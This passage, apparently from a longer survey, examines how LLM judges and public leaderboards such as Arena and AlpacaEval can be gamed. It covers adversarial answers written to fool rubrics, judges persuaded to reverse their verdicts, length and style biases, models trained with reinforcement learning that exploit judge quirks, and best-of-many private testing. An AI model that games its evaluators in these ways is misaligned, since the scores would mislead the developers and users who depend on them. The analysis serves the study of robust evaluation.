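Many tests use people's preferences as the standard, and they can overstate how well a judge performs. A judge can agree with several people's pooled ratings more closely than two people agree with each other, as in the study of Indian languages. Researchers also sometimes select the questions on which people disagreed, which lowers the measured human agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) introduced a matched human baseline and controls for selection, and found that people outperformed the judges overall on all three benchmarks it examined.

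People also make mistakes, especially on difficult mathematics or code, where they may prefer the answer that merely looks more plausible. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *JudgeBench* by using questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave them 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a mistake.

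With Arena-Hard's instructions, GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 56.6% of pairs. Tan and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than guessing. That is a little harsh, since a judge that guessed each verdict at random would contradict itself half the time and score 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 64.3%, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, reached 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. Current models are much stronger than these three.

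Judges were about as accurate at judging answers as at solving the same problems themselves, although GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at doing it and worse at judging code than at writing it. Judges may also find it especially hard to spot the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell to 44.8% on pairs built from its own answers, while GPT-4o's was 53.9% on the same pairs.

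JudgeBench takes both answers in a pair from one model so that judges can't rely on differences in style. This makes it a good test of whether a judge can recognise a correct answer, but it removes the differences that a developer would exploit. Every wrong answer is a failed attempt at the right one. A random set of 350 pairs is also unlikely to include a rare answer that reliably fools the judge, so a judge could score 100% on a test like this and still be easy to game.

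### What judges reward

Changing good answers in a known way reveals more about what affects a judge's verdicts. In 2024, Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the verbose 8-billion-parameter model that had ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, altered all of them in one respect at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
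| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The changes aren't equally large, because one false fact affects only a small part of an answer while sarcasm affects every sentence. Even so, it is hard to defend a scoring system that penalises rudeness about seven times as heavily as an important error. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024 and stronger judges may detect more errors.

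Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness alongside an overall preference. Across the tested models, style ratings had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the test with altered answers, because a judge's overall preference for an answer may raise all its ratings, and better models tend to be better in several ways.

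In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' overall verdicts on Arena-Hard follow from their own ratings on the same five criteria. They fitted a regression that predicts the verdict from the ratings, then measured how much of the variation in verdicts it left unexplained.

| Judge | Variation not explained by its own ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
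| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

A judge with 90% unexplained variation is hardly using the stated criteria consistently. But not all of that variation is error. Judges were told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge might rightly put correctness first for code and style first for a poem. A regression with the same weights for every prompt would leave that variation unexplained.

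When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into ratings for whole models, the criteria explained almost all of the variation. They argue that the conversion hides the inconsistency. Some of the reduction in inconsistency is legitimate, because averaging over 500 prompts removes random noise. But averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for the wrong things, and the final ranking looks equally stable whether or not the judge has one.

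Judges disagree more about which qualities matter than about which answer has more of them. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which plan was better, but all 19 agreed on which was more specific.

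Despite that high average, when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. Judges can easily see whether an answer is detailed, but checking whether the details are true requires knowledge. A model trained against a judge can exploit this by adding detail, which is easier than becoming more accurate.

### Searching for bad answers that score well

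Adversarial evaluation tests a judge by having a person or model try to produce answers that deserve a low score but get a high one. Someone who can't see the judge's scores then checks which of the high-scoring answers are bad. The evaluators publish the success rate, or the highest score that a confirmed bad answer received, beside the judge's average accuracy. They should also publish the number of attempts, since more attempts usually find worse cases.

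The evaluators then repair the judge, usually by changing its instructions or rubric, and repeat the search with a new searcher. The repair may block the tricks that the first searcher tends to use but leave others open, so a searcher whose successes shaped the repair can no longer test it fairly. The same logic applies to a held-out judge.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) applied most of this procedure to general rubrics, which use the same criteria for many prompts, and compared rubrics from its own method with those from five earlier methods. For each criterion, an attacking model wrote 500 answers meant to score high while violating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored them out of 10, and another model, which couldn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring answer was an exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that scored at least 7 and were confirmed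 as exploits.

The table compares the fool rate with the usual measures of a good rubric. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among three judges, where 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy is how often judges using the rubric chose the answer that people preferred.

| Rubric | Agreement between judges | Accuracy | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 67.5% | 52% |
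| AutoRule | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 68.1% | 44% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 68.7% | 30% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46% |
| PReMISE, after repair | 0.52 | 64.9% | 36% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI had almost the same agreement and accuracy, but attackers succeeded far more often against Inverse CAI. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest fool rate. So high agreement between judges doesn't mean a rubric is hard to exploit. If judges all apply a badly worded criterion the same way, an attacker can fool them all.

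To repair a criterion, Roy and colleagues gave a language model examples of answers that the judge had scored correctly and incorrectly. The model suggested changes such as stating when the criterion applies, naming things that shouldn't earn credit, or capping the score if something essential is missing. They accepted a change only if it lowered the fool rate on separate test data and kept the loss of agreement within a set limit. As the table shows, the repair reduced agreement and accuracy very little. When they let agreement fall further, to 0.49, the fool rate dropped to 30%.

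A rubric that fails on more than a third of attacks is still far from robust. Roy and colleagues call the fool rate a lower bound, because stronger attackers might find exploits that theirs missed. But the rate could also be too high, because when three people checked the model that confirmed the exploits, a majority of them agreed with it on only 72.7% of the cases it had flagged. The comparison between rubrics is probably more reliable than the exact rates.

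A search that finds no exploits in a judge doesn't show that the judge has none. Even 500 failed attempts are weak evidence of how a different searcher would do. Reinforcement learning, for example, can generate millions of answers and build on those that score slightly better. A brief search might well have missed the strategy that Liu and colleagues' models found only late in training. An evaluator can reasonably report only how much search a judge withstood, and by which searchers.

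### Verdicts that change under challenge

Judges that give consistent verdicts when a request is repeated can still be easily persuaded to reverse them. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge 100 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts when the request was repeated, but reversed 49% when a follow-up message argued for the answer they had rejected. Appeals to authority were the most effective, reversing 74% of verdicts and lowering agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%.

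In a separate test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for regardless of the original verdict. The judges changed 19% of their verdicts. Some messages supported the verdict already given, which partly explains why the judges didn't change more. The judges were no more likely to choose the answer a message favoured than they were after a neutral request to reconsider. This suggests that pressure made the judges' verdicts less stable but didn't let the researchers steer them towards a chosen answer.

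The judges were slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict (54%) than a correct one (45%). But about two-thirds of the original verdicts were correct, so most reversals made the results worse. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify fragile verdicts, because it was at least 70 out of 100 for all of them.

The study covers only two old, related models, so the rates may not apply to current judges. Benchmarks can avoid the problem by not letting anyone argue with the judge after its verdict, a rule that MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard already follow. The finding matters more for systems in which judges debate each other or developers can appeal a score. It also shows that repeating a judgment, a common check on reliability, measures consistency but not resistance to pressure.

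### Removing the effect of length

Evaluators can also correct the scores computed from a judge's verdicts instead of repairing the judge. The best-known correction is for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo served as both the baseline and the judge.

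The method uses logistic regression, which turns a sum of terms into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \qquad\qquad z = \theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x$$

Here θ is how good the model is relative to the baseline. In the middle term, which represents length, L<sub>m</sub> and L<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ is how much the judge's preference depends on that difference. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less as the difference grows. In the last term, γ<sub>x</sub> is the difficulty of prompt x, and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline.

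The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect the judge's preferences for all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Estimate the difficulty of each prompt from all the models together.
3. For each model separately, find the values of θ, φ and ψ that best predict the judge's preferences.
4. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the chance of winning on each prompt, and average the results.

Suppose the benchmark has only two prompts, and the fit for a model gives θ = −0.2 and φ = 0.8. The model's answer is longer than the baseline's by 1.5 standard deviations on the first prompt and by 0.5 on the second.

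| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Length term | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Prompt term | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Sum with length | 0.82 | −0.13 |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 47% |
| Sum without length | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| Chance of winning at equal length | 52% | 38% |

The uncorrected win rate is the average of 70% and 47%, or about 58%. The corrected rate is 45%, so a model that appeared to beat the baseline now loses to it. The correction relies entirely on the estimate that length contributed 0.72 and 0.37 to the sums, and doesn't involve shortening or rereading any answers.

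Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Uncorrected | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Uncorrected | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The correction removed most of the advantage of asking for detail for GPT-4 Turbo, but for Claude 2.1 it only narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may be real, because detailed answers can be more useful. In a separate experiment, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for.

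The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is encouraging but could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation also doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, since Arena's voters like long answers too.

Length corrections can also be gamed. In a test with manipulated GPT-4 answers, correcting for length raised their win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that limits how much the regression attributes to length. This reduced the win rate of the manipulated answers to 12.2% and barely affected ordinary models.

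The regression estimates the effect of length from differences between prompts. If all of a model's answers were longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the regression would have little basis for separating that effect from the model's quality. The penalty would then lead it to attribute any effect of length to quality.

### Style control on Arena

In August 2024, Arena applied the same idea to people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry fit, for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each difference is divided by the total for the two answers, so before scaling, the length difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

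The fit estimates one set of style coefficients for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. A shared coefficient makes it easier to handle a model whose answers are always long, because the fit can estimate the effect of length from other models' answers. But it assumes that voters reward length equally whichever model wrote the answer.

| Feature | Coefficient |
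|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.031 |
| Headings | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.019 |

In an otherwise even match, being one standard deviation longer raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's rating scale. The same relative difference in bold text is equivalent to about 3 points.

Style control changed some models' ranks considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The highest-ranked model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. The changes show how much the ranking depended on style, but they don't show that any company tried to exploit this.

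Newer models began to sound more enthusiastic, which the four terms didn't measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone, which a language model classified on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With the new terms, models with a lively style, such as Grok-3, dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Arena later used the same technique to correct for the two voting biases it found in 2026.

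### When length and format are part of quality

Sometimes a longer answer wins because it is better. Suppose a model writes longer answers only when it adds a necessary safety warning, and the judge rewards the warning. The model's longer answers will win more often, so setting the regression's length term to zero will remove credit for the warnings. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

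*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates an answer's win rate into a component that doesn't depend on length, which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and one that does, the amount of information. In its experiments, length affected judges' preferences by changing the amount of information. If this is right, a length correction can penalise useful information as well as padding.

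The length people want also varies, and the tone they want depends on the request, so no single correction can be right for all cases. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred answers were more verbose in one of their datasets, Nectar, and less verbose in another, PPE Best-of-K. On Arena, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena thinks this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

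The objection is a good reason to publish both scores. The uncorrected score is a better guide to which answers people choose, and the corrected one to which they would choose if style were equal. If a model's lead disappears after correction, someone should read its answers to find out whether the extra length was useful.

Experiments could settle more of the question than regressions on past votes can. Researchers could write the same information at two lengths and randomly assign which version each voter sees, so that any difference in votes must come from the wording. LMSYS planned such randomised trials. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes another option, stating the desired length in the prompt. The judge then doesn't have to guess how long an answer should be, and an answer that exceeds the limit has failed to follow instructions.

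### Exploits that nobody has listed

A regression can only remove the effects of features that someone has measured. In 2024, a single reply, given to every prompt and unrelated to any of them, topped several automatic benchmarks, including the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. Liu and colleagues' Llama model also scored well on Arena-Hard despite the adjustment for style, because its tricks did not depend on the number of headings or bold passages.

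Evaluators who discover such a trick could write a program to detect it and add another term to the regression. This would work for a mild bias that affects many models to a similar extent, as a cheerful tone might. It makes less sense when an answer is worthless, because the regression would estimate how well the model would have done without the trick, and the model never wrote answers without it. Evaluators should instead repair the judge so that worthless answers lose, then judge every model again.

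## Audits of public leaderboards

Fixing a judge does little good if developers can collect many scores from it and publish only the highest. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large AI companies could do this on Arena. The study combined records of about 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

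Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also enters models. They disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience. Cohere noticed that one of its open models was appearing in few battles, asked the organisers about it in November 2024, and learned during those talks that some companies were privately testing several variants at once. Cohere's grievances influenced which practices the audit examined, but they do not make its findings wrong, and Arena could check most of the counts against its own records.

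### Finding the hidden models

Arena leaves private battles out of the data it publishes. Singh and colleagues therefore collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. By this method, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

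A model's account of its own origin is imperfect evidence. One Meta variant identified itself 73 times, but for a few others the researchers had only one or two answers. Some models that claimed to be ChatGPT belonged to a research project run by LMArena, as Arena was then called. Still, the practice of pre-release testing is not in doubt. In April 2025, Arena celebrated more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models, and it did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply to the paper. In the abstract of the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Singh and colleagues no longer name Meta and refer instead to one provider that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that ranked second.

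### Why the best of several scores is too high

Each score is somewhat above or below the model's true rating by chance. Suppose a developer enters two identical variants and each gets about 1,200 votes, enough for a standard error of 10 points. The two scores will differ by about 11 points on average. Their midpoint equals the true rating on average, and the higher score is half the gap above it, so publishing the higher score gains the developer about 6 points.

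With more variants, the best score is likely to be higher by chance. The table gives the average gain from publishing the best score when all the variants are identical.

| Variants tested | About 1,200 votes each (standard error 10) | 3,000 votes each (standard error 6.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

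The gain rises quickly at first and then slowly. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues estimate it with the formula

$$\text{gain} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

where σ is the standard error and N is the number of variants. This approximation is accurate only for extremely large N. With a standard error of 10, it gives 12 points for two variants instead of 6, and 26 points for 27 variants instead of 20.

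Real variants differ in their true ratings, and most of the disagreement with Arena is about this case. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck again adds a standard error of 10. The highest score will be about 45 points above the true rating of an average variant. True differances account for four-fifths of the variance in the scores (400 out of 500), so about 36 of those points are a real lead with voters and only 9 are luck.

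In their appendix, Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias. LMArena counted only the part due to luck and attributed the rest to a developer finding its best model. Neither account is quite satisfactory. The 36 points would remain however many new votes were collected, so they aren't a statistical error. But they measure what voters prefer, which could be better explanations or more emojis. A developer who tests 27 variants this way is doing best-of-27 selection with Arena's users as the judge, so the users' biases affect which variant wins.

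### The simulated gains and the live test

The paper's May 2025 revision gives two conflicting estimates of the gain from private testing. A summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20 variants. These conflict because both refer to the same simulation, in which testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain. The appendix supports the lower figure, and the NeurIPS slides by Singh and colleagues give neither.

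The 50-point figure isn't a measurement of Arena either, because it depends on how much the variants' true ratings differ, which the researchers had to assume. By the exact calculation, a 50-point gain from 20 variants with 3,000 votes each would require true ratings with a standard deviation of about 26 points. That could be realistic for variants trained in different ways, but only the companies and Arena have the private scores needed to check.

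The live test with Cohere's own models used real votes, but it was much smaller. Two identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The result shows how a developer could benefit from choosing the higher score, but it doesn't show that Arena's ratings are faulty.

The two different candidates for a larger model scored 38 points apart. If voters had liked them equally, a gap that large would appear only about 3% of the time, which suggests that one company's candidates can differ noticeably in their appeal to voters. However, Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the highest and lowest obtained, so a typical gap may be smaller.

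Even without private testing, the top score on a public leaderboard tends to be inflated because it is the highest of many noisy estimates. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, an ICML 2026 paper, examined this with data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking based on automatic tests. When the researchers drew new sets of prompts, the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task. Between 8 and 35 models remained plausible winners at 95% confidence. The top rank was similarly unstable in a simulation of Arena.

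### Unequal shares of the data

Testing on Arena also gives developers data, because a company that serves its model through its own API can see every prompt users send to that model. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

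Part of the imbalance came from how often the site chose each model. On their busiest days in the sample, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of battles, compared with about 3% for the busiest model from the Allen Institute. These peaks are rough because each day had only 100 to 175 recorded battles, and picking each developer's busiest day favours days when a model's share was high by chance. Still, a tenfold difference is too large for chance alone. Under its leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) gave new models five times the normal weight until they had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models three times the normal weight. A company that often released strong models would therefore collect far more data.

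Past prompts are useful to developers because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. A developer could train on past prompts or use them to decide what other training data to collect.

The paper's headline figure of 112% is the relative increase in win rate on Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, after Arena data was added to a Cohere model's training. It isn't a gain in Arena rating, since nobody entered the trained models on Arena. A percentage gain in Arena rating would be meaningless anyway, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps on an Arena-style test, but it doesn't show how many rating points a company gained from its larger share of Arena data.

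### Models that disappeared without notice

The audit also looked at which models the site had stopped showing. Of the 243 public models, 205 appeared in ten battles or fewer on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues describe all 205 as silently removed, but their own breakdown by licence implies that 38 of them were on that list. That leaves 167 models that went inactive without notice.

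The same breakdown shows that the site had stopped using 89% of old open models and 80% of old proprietary ones. The difference in notice was much larger, as about 87% of open models were inactive and unlisted, compared with 50% of proprietary ones. Developers of open models were therefore less likely to know that the ratings had stopped reflecting new prompts and opponents. These figures don't establish that Arena disfavoured open models, which may have been older or weaker on average.

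### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, promoted a model called Maverick and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different version.

LMArena responded within days, writing that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to change its rules, and added the public version to the site. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in those battles.

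The public version did far worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post that puts it in 32nd place, and reports that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The best of 27 identical variants would gain only about 20 points by chance, and in Cohere's test a 38-point gap spanned just nine places.

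Meta did not deny that the two versions differed. In a statement quoted by AiNews, a spokesperson called the experimental model "a chat optimized version" that also did well on Arena, and said the company tries many variants. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, despite its title, that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". Someone comparing models by their scores could easily have missed the difference between the versions, although a careful reader of Meta's announcement could have noticed it.

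The episode is stronger evidence of tailoring than the count of 27 variants, because both companies acknowledged that the model was customised. It doesn't show whether the customised answers were worse, since some users may want a chattier model. The clear fault was crediting the model people could download with a different model's score.

### Arena's reply to the audit

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations and disputed several findings. The table sets out the main disagreements.

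| Claim as LMArena summarised it | LMArena's reply | How the evidence looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models made up only 8.8% | Open models made up 40.9%, including open-weight ones such as Llama | Mostly a matter of definition. The revised paper's two categories add up to 38.6% |
| Private testing can add more than 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks to zero | The 100-point figure has no good support. The 11 points cover luck but not selection for voters' tastes |
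| Identical models can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap | LMArena is right that this is ordinary noise, but a developer can still choose the luckier score |
| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine models since January | The rule was open to all, but it is unclear whether all developers knew about it |
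| The testing policy was unstated | LMArena had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024 | Partly right. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants |
| Arena data can improve performance on Arena by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard and an LLM judge, with no human votes | LMArena is right about what the experiment measured |

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree less about how much luck can raise a model's score than their argument suggests. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues report a gain of 18 points in their appendix. The exact calculation with the same standard error gives 14, and LMArena's figure is 11. A gain of any of these sizes could change a model's rank when several competitors have similar ratings, but it would not lift a mediocre model to the top.

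LMArena also defended giving the best models more battles, saying this makes the site better for users. That seems a fair reason, and the rating calculation can correct for unequal numbers of battles. But the developers of those models still receive extra data.

Before the longer reply, LMArena had answered on social media, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly". Willison found this disappointing because it skipped the point he considered most interesting. If a company can test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score, publishing only that score conceals the selection. He added that the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company is building useful models.

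Fresh votes do remove the bias in the long run, but this can take a while. Suppose a model was selected as the highest-rated of 27 identical variants after 3,000 votes each, so its rating starts about 13 points too high. If Arena then adds 2,000 fresh votes, three-fifths of the votes still come from the original sample, and about 8 points of inflation remain. Reducing the inflation to a tenth of its original size would take 27,000 fresh votes. Calculating the rating from fresh votes alone would remove the inflation immediately, but the margin of error would be wider at first. The delay matters because companies announce their scores at launch, when the inflation is greatest.

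### What Arena changed

In May 2025, LMArena published a new policy that explicitly allowed every developer to test multiple variants. It promised a public list of retired models, starting in June. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised that, starting in July, it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it.

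By April 2026, the rules were stricter in some ways but vaguer in others. Arena now marked a model's score as preliminary if the model had been tested anonymously, however many variants its developer had tried. But the policy replaced the figure of 2,000 votes with "enough", and mentioned releasing only "a fraction" of the platform's data. It doesn't specify whether that fraction includes every vote. If some votes are left out, outsiders can check Arena's method but can't fully reproduce its ranking.

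Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the problem that Llama 4 exposed. A developer who wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The model must be publicly available within two weeks of the score's release.

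Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena adopted the public list of retired models, and its policy now says that it typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with exceptions for the user experience and the integrity of the leaderboard. It did not adopt the proposals to retire equal proportions of open and proprietary models, publish every variant's score, and cap the number of private variants. The last two would have done the most to limit selection. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena still shares its results with them privately.

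Some privacy seems reasonable, because a company may not want competitors to know about an unfinished model, and early feedback can help it avoid releasing a bad one. But Arena could protect those interests and still publish the scores after launch, or at least the number of variants tested, so that readers could roughly allow for luck.

### What outsiders can't see

Singh and colleagues could count the variants Meta tested but couldn't establish why it tested so many. Meta may have been searching for the highest score, collecting prompts, or choosing among candidates that served different purposes, all of which would look the same from outside. The researchers couldn't tell from a private variant's label how its developer had trained it, and they didn't have the variants' scores, so they couldn't calculate how much of the 1417 came from selection or check whether Meta released the variant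 with the highest score.

Internal records could answer more of these questions. A record showing that the developers' only goal was to beat a rival's rating would be evidence of intent. A plan that weighed Arena against tests of accuracy, safety and cost would suggest ordinary product development. But a team that wants a better assistant and trusts voters too much can inflate its score as effectively as one that wants only publicity.

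LMArena removes suspicious votes before it releases battle data, so the auditors couldn't investigate vote manipulation. Other researchers have found that dishonest voters could shift rankings at low cost. The site uses vote limits and automated screening to make this harder.

Judging quality requires checking the answers as well as counting the votes. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings and training data to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*. This suggests that voters often don't check facts. However, the 52% figure should be treated with caution because Surge has a commercial interest in showing that volunteers' votes are inferior to paid ratings, and some disagreements may reflect taste rather than error. The result also conflicts with Chiang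 and colleagues' finding that Arena's voters agreed well with experts. A more convincing check would use a random sample of battles, hide the original votes from the reviewers, and have several people verify each factual claim.

### A leaderboard with paying customers

Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. That September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed results based on feedback from Arena's users. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* reported that the company's value had tripled in seven months. The company shortened its name to Arena later that month.

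By the end of June 2026, Arena's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $100 million, more than triple the December figure. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that customers pay based on how much they use the service, so the figure is not guaranteed future income.

Arena has a conflict of interest because it ranks companies that can also be its customers, and a major customer could leave if a new rule hurt its position. Arena decides which models appear, how often they appear, which votes to discard and how much private testing to allow, though it doesn't decide who wins each battle. The paid service creates a second problem even if Arena treats every company equally. Arena earns money whether developers use its detailed information about voters' preferences to fix real weaknesses or to tailor answers to the voters.

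Arena responds that the public controls the results. Its *$100M in eight months* calls the platform "free and independent", compares voting on it to democracy, and says Arena evaluates models "transparently and openly". Arena's policy adds that anyone can audit the leaderboard using the published code and data. In February 2026, Arena also announced funding for independent research on AI evaluation. Commercial incentives also support Arena's case, since developers would have little reason to pay for results that nobody believed.

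These are reasons to doubt that Arena would openly favour a customer, and none of the evidence here shows that it has. They give less assurance against rules that suit large developers in general, such as allowing private testing. Arena allowed private testing before it sold evaluations, so revenue from those sales can't explain why the practice began, but that revenue now gives Arena a reason to keep it. Outsiders could test for favouritism more directly if Arena published every vote, the number of private variants behind each released model, and a list of the ranked companies that pay it.

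## Hidden tests, submission limits and developers' incentives

Organisers can also keep the same judge but hide the prompts, limit how many scores a developer receives, or change how results are combined into a ranking. Some of these measures work well against developers who learn the quirks of a particular test, but none of them corrects a judge's preference for padded answers.

### How scores leak a hidden test

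Each score that an organiser returns can reveal information about a hidden test's answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 random sets of answers. By luck, some sets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The contestant reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets, so that they also score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote across all 100 sets. The combined answers would score about 60%, or about 71% with 500 random sets. The contestant would still get only about half of any new questions right.

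A developer can do a milder version of this by accident. If they try many small changes to a model and keep each one that raises the score, they will keep some that only help on that test's questions.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits its hidden tests in two. One part determines the public leaderboard scores during the competition, and the other determines the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still become inflated. Kaggle deals with this mainly by limiting how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, by rounding the scores.

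### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule that limits the leak however many times a contestant submits. It uses error rates, so lower is better. The organiser chooses a step size η and follows the same procedure for each submission:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden test.
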